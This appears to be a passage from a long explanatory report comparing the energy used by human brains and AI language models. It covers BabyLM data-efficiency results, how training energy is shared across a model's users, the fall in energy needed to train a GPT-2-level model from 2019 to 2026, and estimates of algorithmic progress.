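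The ten leading entries in that track scored 67 to 73% on grammar, well below GPT-BERT's 81% two years earlier. The cap on repetition is the most likely reason, though entrants now also compete on more measures and the test software has changed. The same entries scored 36 to 41% on everyday physical reasoning, where guessing gives 37.5%. In the 100-million-word track, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the highest world-knowledge score at the time, 59.5%, barely above GPT-BERT's.

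A new track covers English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Qwenfant* (2026) describes an entry that ranked first there when submitted, 11 points above its baseline. The entry's developers had a large language model summarize and translate the training text, so the word count is a misleading measure of what the entry learned from. The 2026 rules count text that another model writes towards the limit, but not the trillions of words that model may have trained on or the energy it used.

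### How far the small models are from children

Grammar scores close to the human 89% overstate how much these models have learned. Bazin and colleagues point out that 89% is how often individual people agreed with the expected answer, while a group's majority answer agreed 96% of the time. They also report that a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of harder constructions, the kind linguists cite when they argue that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar. The model did little better than chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words.

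More text of the same kind may not close the gap. Bazin and colleagues find that models learn much of their grammar from the first 10 million words. With 100 million, they score about the same on the constructions they already handled well and don't improve significantly on the ones they handled badly. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* reports that children made better use of each additional word as their vocabulary grew, while models didn't, even when they trained on speech addressed to children. Models trained on 100 million words also fell well short of children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary conventions of conversation, according to a study that received an award from Charpentier and colleagues.

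The small models use very little energy to learn what they do. The organizers' GPT-BERT, trained on 100 million words, has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens in ten passes over its data, which took 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At the efficiency of Olmo 3's pretraining, that would use about 1.4 kWh, as much as a brain uses in three days. Small runs are usually less efficient, but even at a tenth of that efficiency, training would use only as much energy as a brain does in a month. A model of the same size making 450 passes at Olmo 3's efficiency would use about 65 kWh, as much as a brain uses in four and a half months.

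So a machine limited to a child's words uses far less energy than the child and learns far less. Gul and colleagues decided not to cap computation directly, partly because entries probably don't use more computation than a child's brain does. It is still unknown whether training with as much energy as a child uses could make up for having so little text.

### Fixed text and unlimited computation

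*q0* (2026) and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cite a 2023 finding that training on the same text for up to about four passes is nearly as good as training on fresh text, after which the benefit of repetition fades. With enough passes, a model starts to memorize its examples and gets worse at predicting anything new, which is called overfitting.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and no limit on computation. They used 200 million tokens of web text, or about 150 million words, which is close to what a person takes in while growing up. With the usual settings, making more passes over the text or using a larger model eventually made the predictions worse.

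Two changes helped. The first was much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorizing by pulling every parameter towards zero during training. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the standard one, and with it, performance kept improving as models got larger. The second was ensembling, which averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text from different random starts. Their preferred explanation is that each model picks up different features of the text. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the best result projected for a single model of any size.

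They measured the gain by how much more text the standard method would need to predict equally well. It would need 2.3 times as much text to match stronger weight decay, in the limit of an infinitely large model, and 5.2 times as much to match stronger weight decay with ensembling, again in the limit. It would need 3.75 times as much to match the best ensemble they trained, which combined five models of 1.4 billion parameters each.

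That saving in data clearly took more energy. Under the tuning rule, each of the five models made 16 passes over the text, so together they did 80 times the work of one such model reading it once. The total is about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 170 kWh at Olmo 3's efficiency, which is nearly as much energy as a brain uses in a year. A single model reading 3.75 times as much text once would need about a twentieth of the computation, but it wouldn't predict as well, because the standard method in the comparison also repeats its text. Matching the five models' predictions with more text would therefore take more than a twentieth of their computation.

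The same is true of their most striking result. When they trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model further on mathematics, an ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens did slightly better than one model trained on the full 73 billion. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. But each of the eight models made at least two passes through the 4 billion tokens, so the ensemble processed at least 64 billion in total and saved little or no computation.

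Later work has reduced the data needed even further. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on 1 billion. One training pass over the 100 million tokens takes the ensemble 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while a model sized by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter would need only 3 × 10¹⁷ for the full billion. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that training on rephrased versions of the text adds to the benefit of ensembling.

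Some of the extra computation may be avoidable. *q0* builds its ensemble from snapshots of a model taken at different points in training, instead of training every member from scratch. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model on text written by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage at an eighth of the size. The smaller model takes less computation to run, but the ensemble still has to be trained first.

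These methods exist because developers expect to run short of text before chips. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computation used in pretraining grows fourfold. To reduce energy use, a method would have to let a model learn more from each example without proportionally more computation, as children seem to do. A fivefold or tenfold saving in data is also small compared with a 100,000-fold gap, though nobody has shown how far such savings can go.

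### What children see, touch and do

Counting words may be the wrong way to measure how much data a child learns from. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that children take in far more information than language models do, mostly through their eyes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumed that each of the 2 million fibres in the two optic nerves carries about 10 bytes a second, which gives 20 megabytes a second and about 10¹⁵ bytes in total. He put the text used to train a large language model at 2 × 10¹³ bytes, a fiftieth as much. Qwen3 was trained on more text, 36 trillion tokens, and at LeCun's two bytes per token the child has taken in about 15 times as much data.

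If that is the right count, children have had more data than the models and aren't unusually efficient with it. The energy comparison is the same either way, because the reference human's 3.5 MWh already includes the energy used for seeing, hearing and moving.

But a byte of vision is worth much less than a byte of text. A child who looks at the same kitchen for an hour receives billions of bytes, nearly all of which repeat what came a moment before. LeCun's raw rate may also be too high. A 2006 study led by Kristin Koch estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. That is 2.5 megabytes a second for both eyes, an eighth of LeCun's figure.

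In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech go much further, estimating that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second, whether they are typing, playing a video game or memorizing a deck of cards. At that rate, 16,000 hours comes to 72 megabytes, less than the text of a child's 100 million words. This is surely too low as a measure of what a child learns from, because it describes how fast people turn what they perceive into choices, and the visual system could learn from much that never affects a choice. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 10 million, and no one has measured how much of what reaches the eye helps a child learn.

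Mueller and colleagues note that blind children learn language largely without issue, although other research links sight to faster learning. So children can't need 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data to learn language from so few words. But this doesn't show that words alone are enough, because blind children still hear tone of voice, handle objects and get responses when they speak, none of which a model gets from text. They also inherit the same brain structure as other children.

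In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tested what a machine could learn from what one child saw and heard. A head-mounted camera, which a boy called Sam wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, recorded 61 hours, about 1% of his waking life. They trained a network on still frames from the video paired with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. One part of the network turned the images into lists of numbers, and another did the same for the words. Training made the two lists more similar when a frame and an utterance had occurred together, and less similar when they hadn't.

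They then gave the network a word and four images, and it picked the right image 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 67% on the same test. When the researchers shuffled the pairs so that words no longer matched what Sam was seeing, the score fell to about chance.

The network learned from very little language. *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input* (2024) lists the transcripts from Sam's camera among three single-child collections of 210,000 to 240,000 tokens each, about a five-hundredth of a child's 130 million. The test covered only 22 categories, mostly things a toddler sees every day, such as balls and cars, and required matching names to pictures, not grammar or reasoning. Within those limits, the result shows that a general learning method can connect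 words to objects from a tiny part of one child's experience.

Sight might therefore supply what models trained only on words lack most. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained language models on transcripts of videos from individual children aged 6 to 36 months. With more text, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on artificial text. However, images have not yet helped much in BabyLM. The competition ran a separate track for models that learn from both images and words, and Gul and colleagues report that no entry ever beat the organizers' baselines. The organizers closed the track in 2026.

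## Dividing the training energy among a model's users

A developer can copy a trained model to any number of computers without training it again, but every child has to learn from scratch. Olin-Ammentorp points out that each copy is exact because the parameters are digital numbers. Nobody can copy the synapses of one trained brain into another. This supports Altman's third claim, that we should compare the energy a person and a model use to answer a question once both have learned. If a billion people use a model, each accounts for very little of its training energy.

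### Answering without counting training

Altman is roughly right about short answers. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a large model in a busy data centre uses a median of 0.31 Wh per query. A typical answer is 300 tokens, or about 225 words. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a 20 W brain uses 6 joules per word when speaking at about 200 words a minute. Saying 225 words aloud would therefore use 0.38 Wh, slightly more than the model. Writing them at Mark Twain's pace of 300 words an hour would use 15 Wh, nearly 50 times as much as the model.

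The model's low figure also depends on having many users at once. Moving parameters out of a chip's memory takes a lot of energy, so operators process many users' requests together, in a "batch", and move the parameters once for all of them. Olin-Ammentorp's formula for this amounts to:

**energy per token ≈ m + k ÷ batch size**

Here k is the energy used to move the parameters and m is the energy each extra request adds. Someone running a large model alone uses all of k for every token, whereas a brain is efficient even with one user.

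### Adding a share of the training

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If that many people used Grok 4, whose training took an estimated 310 GWh, each user's share of the training energy would be about 0.26 kWh, which a human brain uses in about 13 hours. Grok 4 never had that many users, so this figure only illustrates the scale.

Dividing the training energy by answers is more informative than dividing it by users, because some people use a model far more than others. Spread over a trillion answers, the training energy comes to about 0.3 Wh per answer, about the same as the 0.3 Wh used to generate each one. At a billion answers a day, a model would take nearly three years to give a trillion.

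The average answer probably uses more than 0.3 Wh, because a few long answers raise the average and some servers sit idle. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that answering a billion queries uses 0.7 GWh, or 1.7 GWh if a tenth of them need long reasoning. At a billion queries a day, answering would use as much energy as Grok 4's training in about 15 months, or in about six months with the long reasoning included.

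We can also divide a person's learning energy over the hours they work. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours, so the reference human's 3.5 MWh comes to 44 Wh per hour worked. That is more than double the 20 Wh the brain uses during that hour.

The model's share of training energy falls below the human's after this many uses:

**break-even uses = training energy ÷ (44 Wh × hours of human work each use replaces)**

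The table applies this to the energy used in Grok 4's final training run and to the energy used in all of its research and development. That total might be 1.3 to 3.1 TWh, if final runs are as small a share of the total at xAI as at other developers.

| Human work replaced by each use | Human learning energy for that work | Break-even uses, final run only | Break-even uses, with development |
|---|---|---|---|
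| 1 minute | 0.73 Wh | 430 billion | 1.8–4.3 trillion |
| 10 minutes | 7.3 Wh | 43 billion | 180–430 billion |
| 1 hour | 44 Wh | 7.1 billion | 30–71 billion |
| 8 hours | 350 Wh | 890 million | 3.7–8.9 billion |

To break even in any row of the final-run column, the model has to do as much work as 89,000 people do in their careers, because its training took as much energy as 89,000 reference humans. Divided among 1.2 billion users, that is about six hours of work per user, or 350 answers that each do one minute of work. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) cites a Reuters report that the average ChatGPT user sent about eight queries a day in April 2025. At that rate, the model would break even in about six weeks.

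Questions that a person can answer in less than 17 seconds are an exception, because the model uses more energy on them no matter how many people share its training. A person's work takes 64 Wh an hour, counting the energy used for learning as well as for the work itself, so 17 seconds of it takes as much energy as a 0.3 Wh answer from the model.

### When the advantage shrinks

With a million users, each person's share of Grok 4's training would be 310 kWh, as much as a human brain uses in 21 months. With 89,000 users, each share would equal the reference human's full 3.5 MWh.

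The programmer Simon Willison quotes rare lifetime figures that the French company Mistral published for its model Mistral Large 2. Training the model and running it for 18 months emitted 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, as much as 18 billion 400-token answers at 1.14 grams each. If Mistral served fewer than 9 billion such answers in that time, training accounted for over half the total.

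Developers also replace their models quickly. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and withdrew it on 15 May 2026 from its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. It now redirects requests to Grok 4.3, according to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*. Spread over those 310 days, the training energy comes to 1 GWh a day. To break even in that time, Grok 4 would have had to give 1.4 billion one-minute answers a day. A human career lasts 47 times as long as Grok 4 was in service. Some of the energy spent training a model may still be useful after the model is withdrawn, though, if the developer builds the next one by training the old one further.

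Including the energy used for development raises the break-even point by a factor of four to ten. Development belongs in a calculation of energy per use because the developer used that energy to make the product. But then the human total should arguably include the approximately 40 MWh used for schooling, which would roughly offset the increase.

Long tasks change the result much more. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of published estimates, gives 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer, 150 Wh for a task delegated to an AI agent and 2,150 Wh for a day of a software developer's work with coding agents. At 150 Wh each, 2.1 billion tasks would use as much energy as Grok 4's training. That is fewer than two tasks for each of 1.2 billion users. If each user delegates many such tasks, training is a small part of the total, and the comparison depends mainly on the energy used to run the model.

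Even if training used no energy, a 150 Wh task would have to replace at least 2 hours and 20 minutes of human work for the model to use less energy than the person's brain. The developer's day of agent use would have to replace 34 hours of work. Counting the whole body at 100 W, for both learning and working, reduces these times to 28 minutes and about seven hours. The developer is also still working, so only the work agents add to what that person would have done alone counts toward these totals.

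The figure of 150 Wh appears to come from one heavy user, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, he counted the tokens in eight weeks of his logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model and used about 170 kWh, with a plausible range of 70 to 330 kWh. About 96% of the tokens were earlier material that the agent reread at each step. At that rate, he would use about 1.1 MWh a year, as much as six brains. In a little over three years, his agents would use as much energy as the reference human's brain does in 20 years.

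### Early estimates for GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, argues that we should consider how the resources used in training are "amortized over the lifetime of a model", meaning spread across all its uses. It estimates that generating 100 pages of text takes about 0.4 kWh, or 4 Wh a page. It adds that developers can use one large model to make smaller ones that take less energy to run. Patterson and colleagues note that a general model may also save energy because it doesn't need retraining for every new task.

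At 4 Wh a page, GPT-3 would have to write about 320 million pages to match the 1,287 MWh used to train it. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* cites a report that GPT-3 was at one point generating 4.5 billion words a day. At that rate, and with 250 to 500 words a page, it would take three to five weeks to write that many pages. For Noor itself, the paper calculates a break-even point of 3 billion tokens, less than GPT-3's reported daily output.

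The 4 Wh figure may be too low. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023) notes that OpenAI gave no details and probably counted only the GPUs' energy. It cites 16 Wh for a medium-sized request to Falcon-180B, a model of similar size. Higher running energy makes training a smaller share of the total but each answer less efficient.

Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 Wh per message to a free chatbot includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT query, excluding development energy. The difference suggests that development accounts for about half of Ostrovsky's figure, but this is only a rough guide because the estimates cover different models and Epoch considered its own pessimistic.

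### Writing and illustrating

Tomlinson and colleagues divided training emissions among queries to compare AI directly with human work. They assumed that ChatGPT answered 10 million queries a day and that OpenAI retrained it every month. Dividing GPT-3's 552 tonnes of training emissions by 300 million queries gives 1.84 grams per query. Running the model adds 0.38 grams, so training accounts for over 80% of the 2.2-gram total. If the model had been used for ten months at the same rate, training would have accounted for 0.18 grams per query.

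"The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans" concludes that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide equivalent than a person per page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less per image. The image comparison assumes that an illustrator takes 3.2 hours. The text ratios look too high. The paper estimates 1,400 grams for a page by a US writer and 2.2 grams for a page by ChatGPT, which is a ratio of about 640, but it reports 1,100. Even so, a laptop running while a person writes the page emits 27 grams, 12 times as much as the ChatGPT query.

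Yann LeCun publicized the result as a reduction of "3 to 4 orders of magnitude", which is more than the paper claims. Sasha Luccioni, who led the study of BLOOM's emissions, told VentureBeat that it makes no sense to attribute a person's whole carbon footprint to their profession, or to compare people with objects. She also said that too little is known about GPT's hardware and energy use to estimate its footprint.

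Stefan Pauliuk, writing for the International Society for Industrial Ecology, objected that people generate several AI drafts for each page they keep, while the figure for human writing speed already includes corrections. By Tomlinson and colleagues' figures, AI would still emit less than a human writer unless each page took more than 640 drafts. But if we count only the energy used by the writer's brain, a page takes about 17 Wh, and ChatGPT's 2.2 grams of CO2e correspond to 5 or 6 Wh of electricity, so three drafts would erase AI's advantage. Pauliuk's objection is therefore much stronger when combined with his other one, that the writer's total shouldn't include holidays and home heating.

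The comparison is also lopsided in the other direction, because it includes the model's training but not the writer's upbringing. Twenty years of emissions at the US average of 15 tonnes a year, spread over 80,000 working hours, would add 3.8 kg an hour to the writer's 1.7 kg.

In an article from UC Irvine (2023), Tomlinson defended using a human as the benchmark. He said that AI is "a train wreck" compared with a word processor, but that its role is that of a human collaborator.

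In *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) compared the energy a person and a model use to write a page, leaving out training for both, as Altman proposed. They estimated that Meta's Llama-3-70B uses 20 Wh to write 500 words. A US resident uses 850 Wh, or about 40 times as much, based on a share of household electricity for the 100 minutes the page takes. An Indian resident uses only 3.4 times as much as the model, and they warn that larger models could use more than a person. The brain alone would use 33 Wh, less than twice as much as the model.

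Their figure for the model is probably far too high for a busy service. Oviedo and colleagues estimate 0.09 Wh for a typical answer from a similar model, which works out to about 0.2 Wh for 500 words. They attribute high estimates to tests that don't process many requests at the same time.

Ren and colleagues defend counting a worker's wider energy use by arguing that an employer rents part of a person's life, not just the effort of typing. That is a reasonable way to divide the energy a society already uses, but it doesn't measure how much energy a company saves by using a chatbot.

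### Cost per use and efficiency of learning

Amortization measures the energy needed to use a skill, not how efficiently the learner acquired it. If the number of users doubles, each user's share of the training energy halves, but the total training energy and what the model learned stay the same. The number of users also doesn't show whether a better algorithm could learn the same things with fewer operations. Olin-Ammentorp finds, without contradiction, that language models use less energy per word than people and that people learn far more efficiently.

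A model's training energy can be divided among its users only while they can all use the same parameters. Those parameters normally stay fixed after training, whereas people keep learning from their work. If each user needed a model that kept learning from that user's experience, the energy for the extra training could not be divided, because it would serve only that user.

As a model gives more answers, its training energy per answer falls but its total energy use rises. If Grok 4 gave a trillion answers at 0.3 Wh each, training and answering together would use about 610 GWh. With ten trillion answers, the training share would fall to 0.03 Wh per answer, but the total would rise to 3,300 GWh. Ostrovsky reports that growth in model size and demand has outweighed the savings from better hardware and software. Hausfather describes this as the Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient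 leads people to use more of it. He cites Google's claim that the energy for a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, but his own agent prompts use about 600 times as much energy as a chat prompt.

People also share what they learn, through teaching, books and skilled work. A doctor who sees four patients an hour for 80,000 hours sees 320,000 patients, so each patient's share of the energy the doctor's brain used by age 20 is 11 Wh. A book can reach millions of readers, but each must spend time and energy learning from it. Thirteen hours of reading, enough for two ordinary books, takes as much brain energy as one user's 0.26 kWh share of Grok 4's training. The reader then knows part of what the authors knew, while the model's user has access to everything the model learned but must query it again, using more energy, for each new answer.

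## GPT-2 in 2019 and in 2026

Better chips, methods and data can reduce the energy needed to train a model. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, spent $73 training a model that slightly outperformed it, about a six-hundredth of the usual estimate of the original's cost. The energy fell less, by a factor of about 220, from roughly 6.8 MWh to 31 kWh. Training GPT-2 took nearly twice as much energy as the reference human's brain uses in 20 years, while training the 2026 model took as much as that brain uses in two months.

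### The run in January 2026

Karpathy's nanochat is a short program for training a chatbot from scratch on one server with eight H100 chips. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) measures success by CORE, a score that combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, and Karpathy's model scored 0.2585 after 3.04 hours of training, or 24 chip-hours. The training used about 31 kWh if each chip-hour took 1.28 kWh, the average (with overheads) in Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

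The time kept falling over the next few weeks, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*. The table converts each record to energy in the same way.

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Training time | Energy | Equivalent brain time at 20 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | First record | 3.04 hours | 31 kWh | 65 days |
| 2 February | 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic | 2.91 hours | 30 kWh | 62 days |
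| 5 February | More text processed before each update | 2.76 hours | 28 kWh | 59 days |
| 3 March | A different dataset | 2.02 hours | 21 kWh | 43 days |
| 9 March | Changes found by an AI agent | 1.80 hours | 18 kWh | 38 days |

RepoPilot, a site with machine-written summaries of software projects, lists a further record of 1.65 hours on 14 March, which would be 17 kWh.

The biggest improvement came from changing the dataset. Karpathy had tried several replacements for his original data, but each made the model worse. Another contributor then found that Nvidia's ClimbMix worked better. The AI agent made its improvements without human help, by testing changes on a 12-layer model that trains in about five minutes. Those improvements also worked on the 24-layer model that set the record.

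Many of nanochat's methods came from the NanoGPT speedrun, an older contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records in that contest between May 2024 and March 2026. It uses them to compare how much people and AI agents contribute, and cautions that improvements to models this small may not carry over to frontier models.

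nanochat's scores are close to GPT-2's but vary between runs. Karpathy repeated the 3 March run seven times and got scores from 0.251 to 0.268. The average beat GPT-2, but three of the seven runs didn't. GPT-2 is also weak by current standards, and nanochat's documentation compares talking to the model with talking to a kindergartener. At a constant 20 W, a five-year-old's brain has used about 0.9 MWh, 28 times as much energy as the January run, though, as in the comparison with BERT, the child has learned far more.

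### What OpenAI used in 2019

Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on "32 TPU v3 chips" for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. These were 32 boards of four chips each, or 128 chips in total, since Google rented out the TPU v3 by the board and $8 was the hourly price of one. Synced (2019) reports that GPT-2 used 256 cores for $256 an hour, which matches 32 boards at $8 each, with two cores per chip.

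The units confused people at the time, too. In the Hacker News thread *How much would it cost to replicate GPT-2's model?*, one reply quotes a price of $2,048 an hour, which mistakenly counts each core as a whole board. The same reply includes a correction to 32 boards.

Patterson and colleagues measured an average of 283 W per TPU v3 chip while training four other models, including the chip's share of memory, fans and the host processor. They give a PUE of 1.11 for one of Google's data centres. The energy for GPT-2 is then:

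**128 chips × 168 hours × 283 W × 1.11 = 6.8 MWh**

With only 32 chips it would be 1.7 MWh, and the fall to 31 kWh would be 54-fold instead of 220-fold.

The training time is less certain than the number of chips. Synced notes that OpenAI didn't publish it, and Karpathy's sources for his figure of one week are a Reddit thread and a model card. If GPT-2 was trained on 100 billion tokens, a common estimate, its training took 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the speed Patterson and colleagues report for a smaller Transformer, 128 chips could do that in 32 hours and would use only 1.3 MWh. Either OpenAI's chips ran at a fifth of that speed, or the model was trained on more text, or the run was much shorter than a week. If the run was that short, the energy needed to train GPT-2 has fallen only about 40-fold.

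Neither total includes experiments. One person in the Hacker News thread suggested multiplying GPT-2's cost by 10 or 100 to account for OpenAI's trial runs. The 31 kWh leaves out Karpathy's own trials and the work behind everything he borrowed from the speedrun.

The energy used to train GPT-2 fell less than the cost because renting hardware became cheaper per kilowatt-hour used. In 2019, a TPU v3 chip cost $2 an hour to rent and used about 0.31 kWh in that time, including cooling. In 2026, an H100 cost $3 an hour and used 1.28 kWh. Each dollar of rental therefore corresponded to 2.7 times as much energy in 2026 as in 2019, which accounts for the whole difference between the 600-fold fall in cost and the 220-fold fall in energy.

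### Where the saving came from

Karpathy attributes the 600-fold fall in cost to hardware, software, algorithms and data, without saying how much each contributed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) roughly splits the fall into four factors, as a plausibility check rather than a measurement. Three of them can also apply to energy, but the hardware factor describes price, so an energy estimate needs a different one.

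| Source of the saving | Cost, as Byrnes splits it | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Software that uses the chips better | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Learning algorithms | 5-fold | 5-fold |
| Data | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| Total | 600-fold | 220-fold |

The factor of 2.2 is what remains after dividing the total by the other three factors, but the chips' specifications support it. Including overheads, a TPU v3 could perform at most about 330 billion operations per joule and an H100 about 780 billion, which is 2.3 times as many. The H100 went on sale in 2022, so a newer chip would probably have saved more energy.

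The software improvements include FlashAttention, which relates each token to earlier ones while moving less data in and out of memory. Karpathy's chips ran at about half their 16-bit peak, which is unusually fast for a training run. The algorithms include Muon, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters. The model also has about 150 million extra parameters that it looks up rather than multiplies by, so they need almost no computation. Three of every four layers look back over only the last 1,024 tokens.

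Data is the largest factor in the table and the hardest to interpret. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's text from web pages that Reddit users linked to, whereas the January run used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages. Byrnes expects this difference to matter a great deal, since CORE tests knowledge and reasoning. But OpenAI didn't choose its data to suit those tests. GPT-2 might still be better at continuing a news story or a joke, and a comparison on that kind of text could show a much smaller saving.

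Counting operations avoids the uncertainty about OpenAI's chips. The January run took 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and GPT-2 took 21 times as many if it saw 100 billion tokens. By some estimates, GPT-2 went through its text about twice as many times, which would make the reduction 44-fold, close to the 40-fold that Byrnes's factors for algorithms and data imply. Over seven years, the operations needed fell by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year.

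### Estimates of yearly progress

That rate is slow compared with those found in research on algorithmic progress, which measures how fast the training computation needed for a fixed ability falls. The best-known estimate is from 2024, when Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI found that it fell by a factor of three each year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, training GPT-2 would have taken about 2,200 times fewer operations by 2026, rather than 21 or 44 times fewer. Their estimate covers only pretraining and measures ability by how well models predict text.

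A newer estimate uses a broader measure of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's position on the scale depends on its training computation and the quality of its algorithms and data:

**capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b**

Here *k* is how much capability a model gains from more computation, and *b* is the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes in the same family, which share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. Tracking the models with the highest *b* instead of the most capable ones gives a ninefold fall.

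These numbers depend heavily on *k*, which comes from only 12 models in three of Meta's Llama families. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold fall, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a 20-fold one. Ho and colleagues put the overall range at 1 to 50.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The analysis takes a level of ability, finds the smallest amount of computation that had produced it by each date, and fits a line to those points. Across many levels, the computation needed falls by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

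MIRI's method measures how the computation needed for an ability falls after some model first reaches it. This suits the question of when Grok 4's ability will take less energy, but if the first model used more computation than it needed, the method can count later models' savings as progress. Anson Ho gives an extreme example in Epoch AI's newsletter. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold fall every month would be a 244-million-fold fall in a year. Algorithms are very unlikely to have improved that fast, and xAI probably used more computation than it needed.

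The estimates also count different kinds of training. MIRI's estimate includes reasoning models, whose long chains of thought reduce the computation needed in training but increase the energy used for each answer. Benchmarks cause a further problem because developers may train models for the tests, and developers of later models have had more opportunity to do so.

Ho's best guess, covering all stages of training, is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He points out that this seems hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient, and the two designs aren't different enough to explain that. He thinks better data explains much of it, and that some of the apparent progress comes from a few old inventions working better in larger models.

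Byrnes is more sceptical. He thinks improvements to the learning algorithm itself have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the Transformer, the network design that GPT-2 and nearly all later language models use. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has estimated that better algorithms and more efficient use of chips together raise efficiency about fourfold a year. That would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes finds implausible. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice, for instance when engineers work to keep a larger cluster as busy as a smaller one. Byrnes also says that he has no experience of training language models and that Amodei knows far more about it.

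### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which inventions produced the estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They trained small Transformers, swapped individual components for older versions, and measured how much more computation the models needed to predict text equally well. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to Transformers, reduced it 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

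They then trained both types of model at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the largest models of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold advantage for an early Transformer. The other gain that grew with size came from the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters against text, which they put at 3.7-fold. All the other gains they counted, including those from models that use only some of their parameters at a time, combined to 2.6-fold.

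Together, these improvements multiply to about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress over the whole period could be as little as 20-fold, less than the improvement in computer hardware over a decade.

So a steady yearly gain doesn't require steady invention. If researchers had invented nothing after the Transformer but kept training larger models, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would still have grown every year. A study that compared new models with LSTMs would have counted this growth as algorithmic progress, while a study that compared them with the previous year's Transformers would have found none.

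This helps explain why the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell so slowly. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the largest gain, the switch to that design, came before 2019. Whenever a method reduces the computation needed for a fixed ability, later methods are applied to a smaller training run, while frontier runs keep growing. Karpathy's run used about a ten-millionth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

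GPT-2's rate also can't simply be applied to Grok 4, because some methods help large models more and others may help them less. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which using only some of a model's parameters for each token gives 7-fold or 20-fold savings in large runs, far more than the twofold saving that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. These savings increase as runs grow. Forethought also cites a study in which filtering the training data improved small runs but harmed very large ones. If that is right, part of nanochat's eightfold gain from data might disappear in frontier runs.

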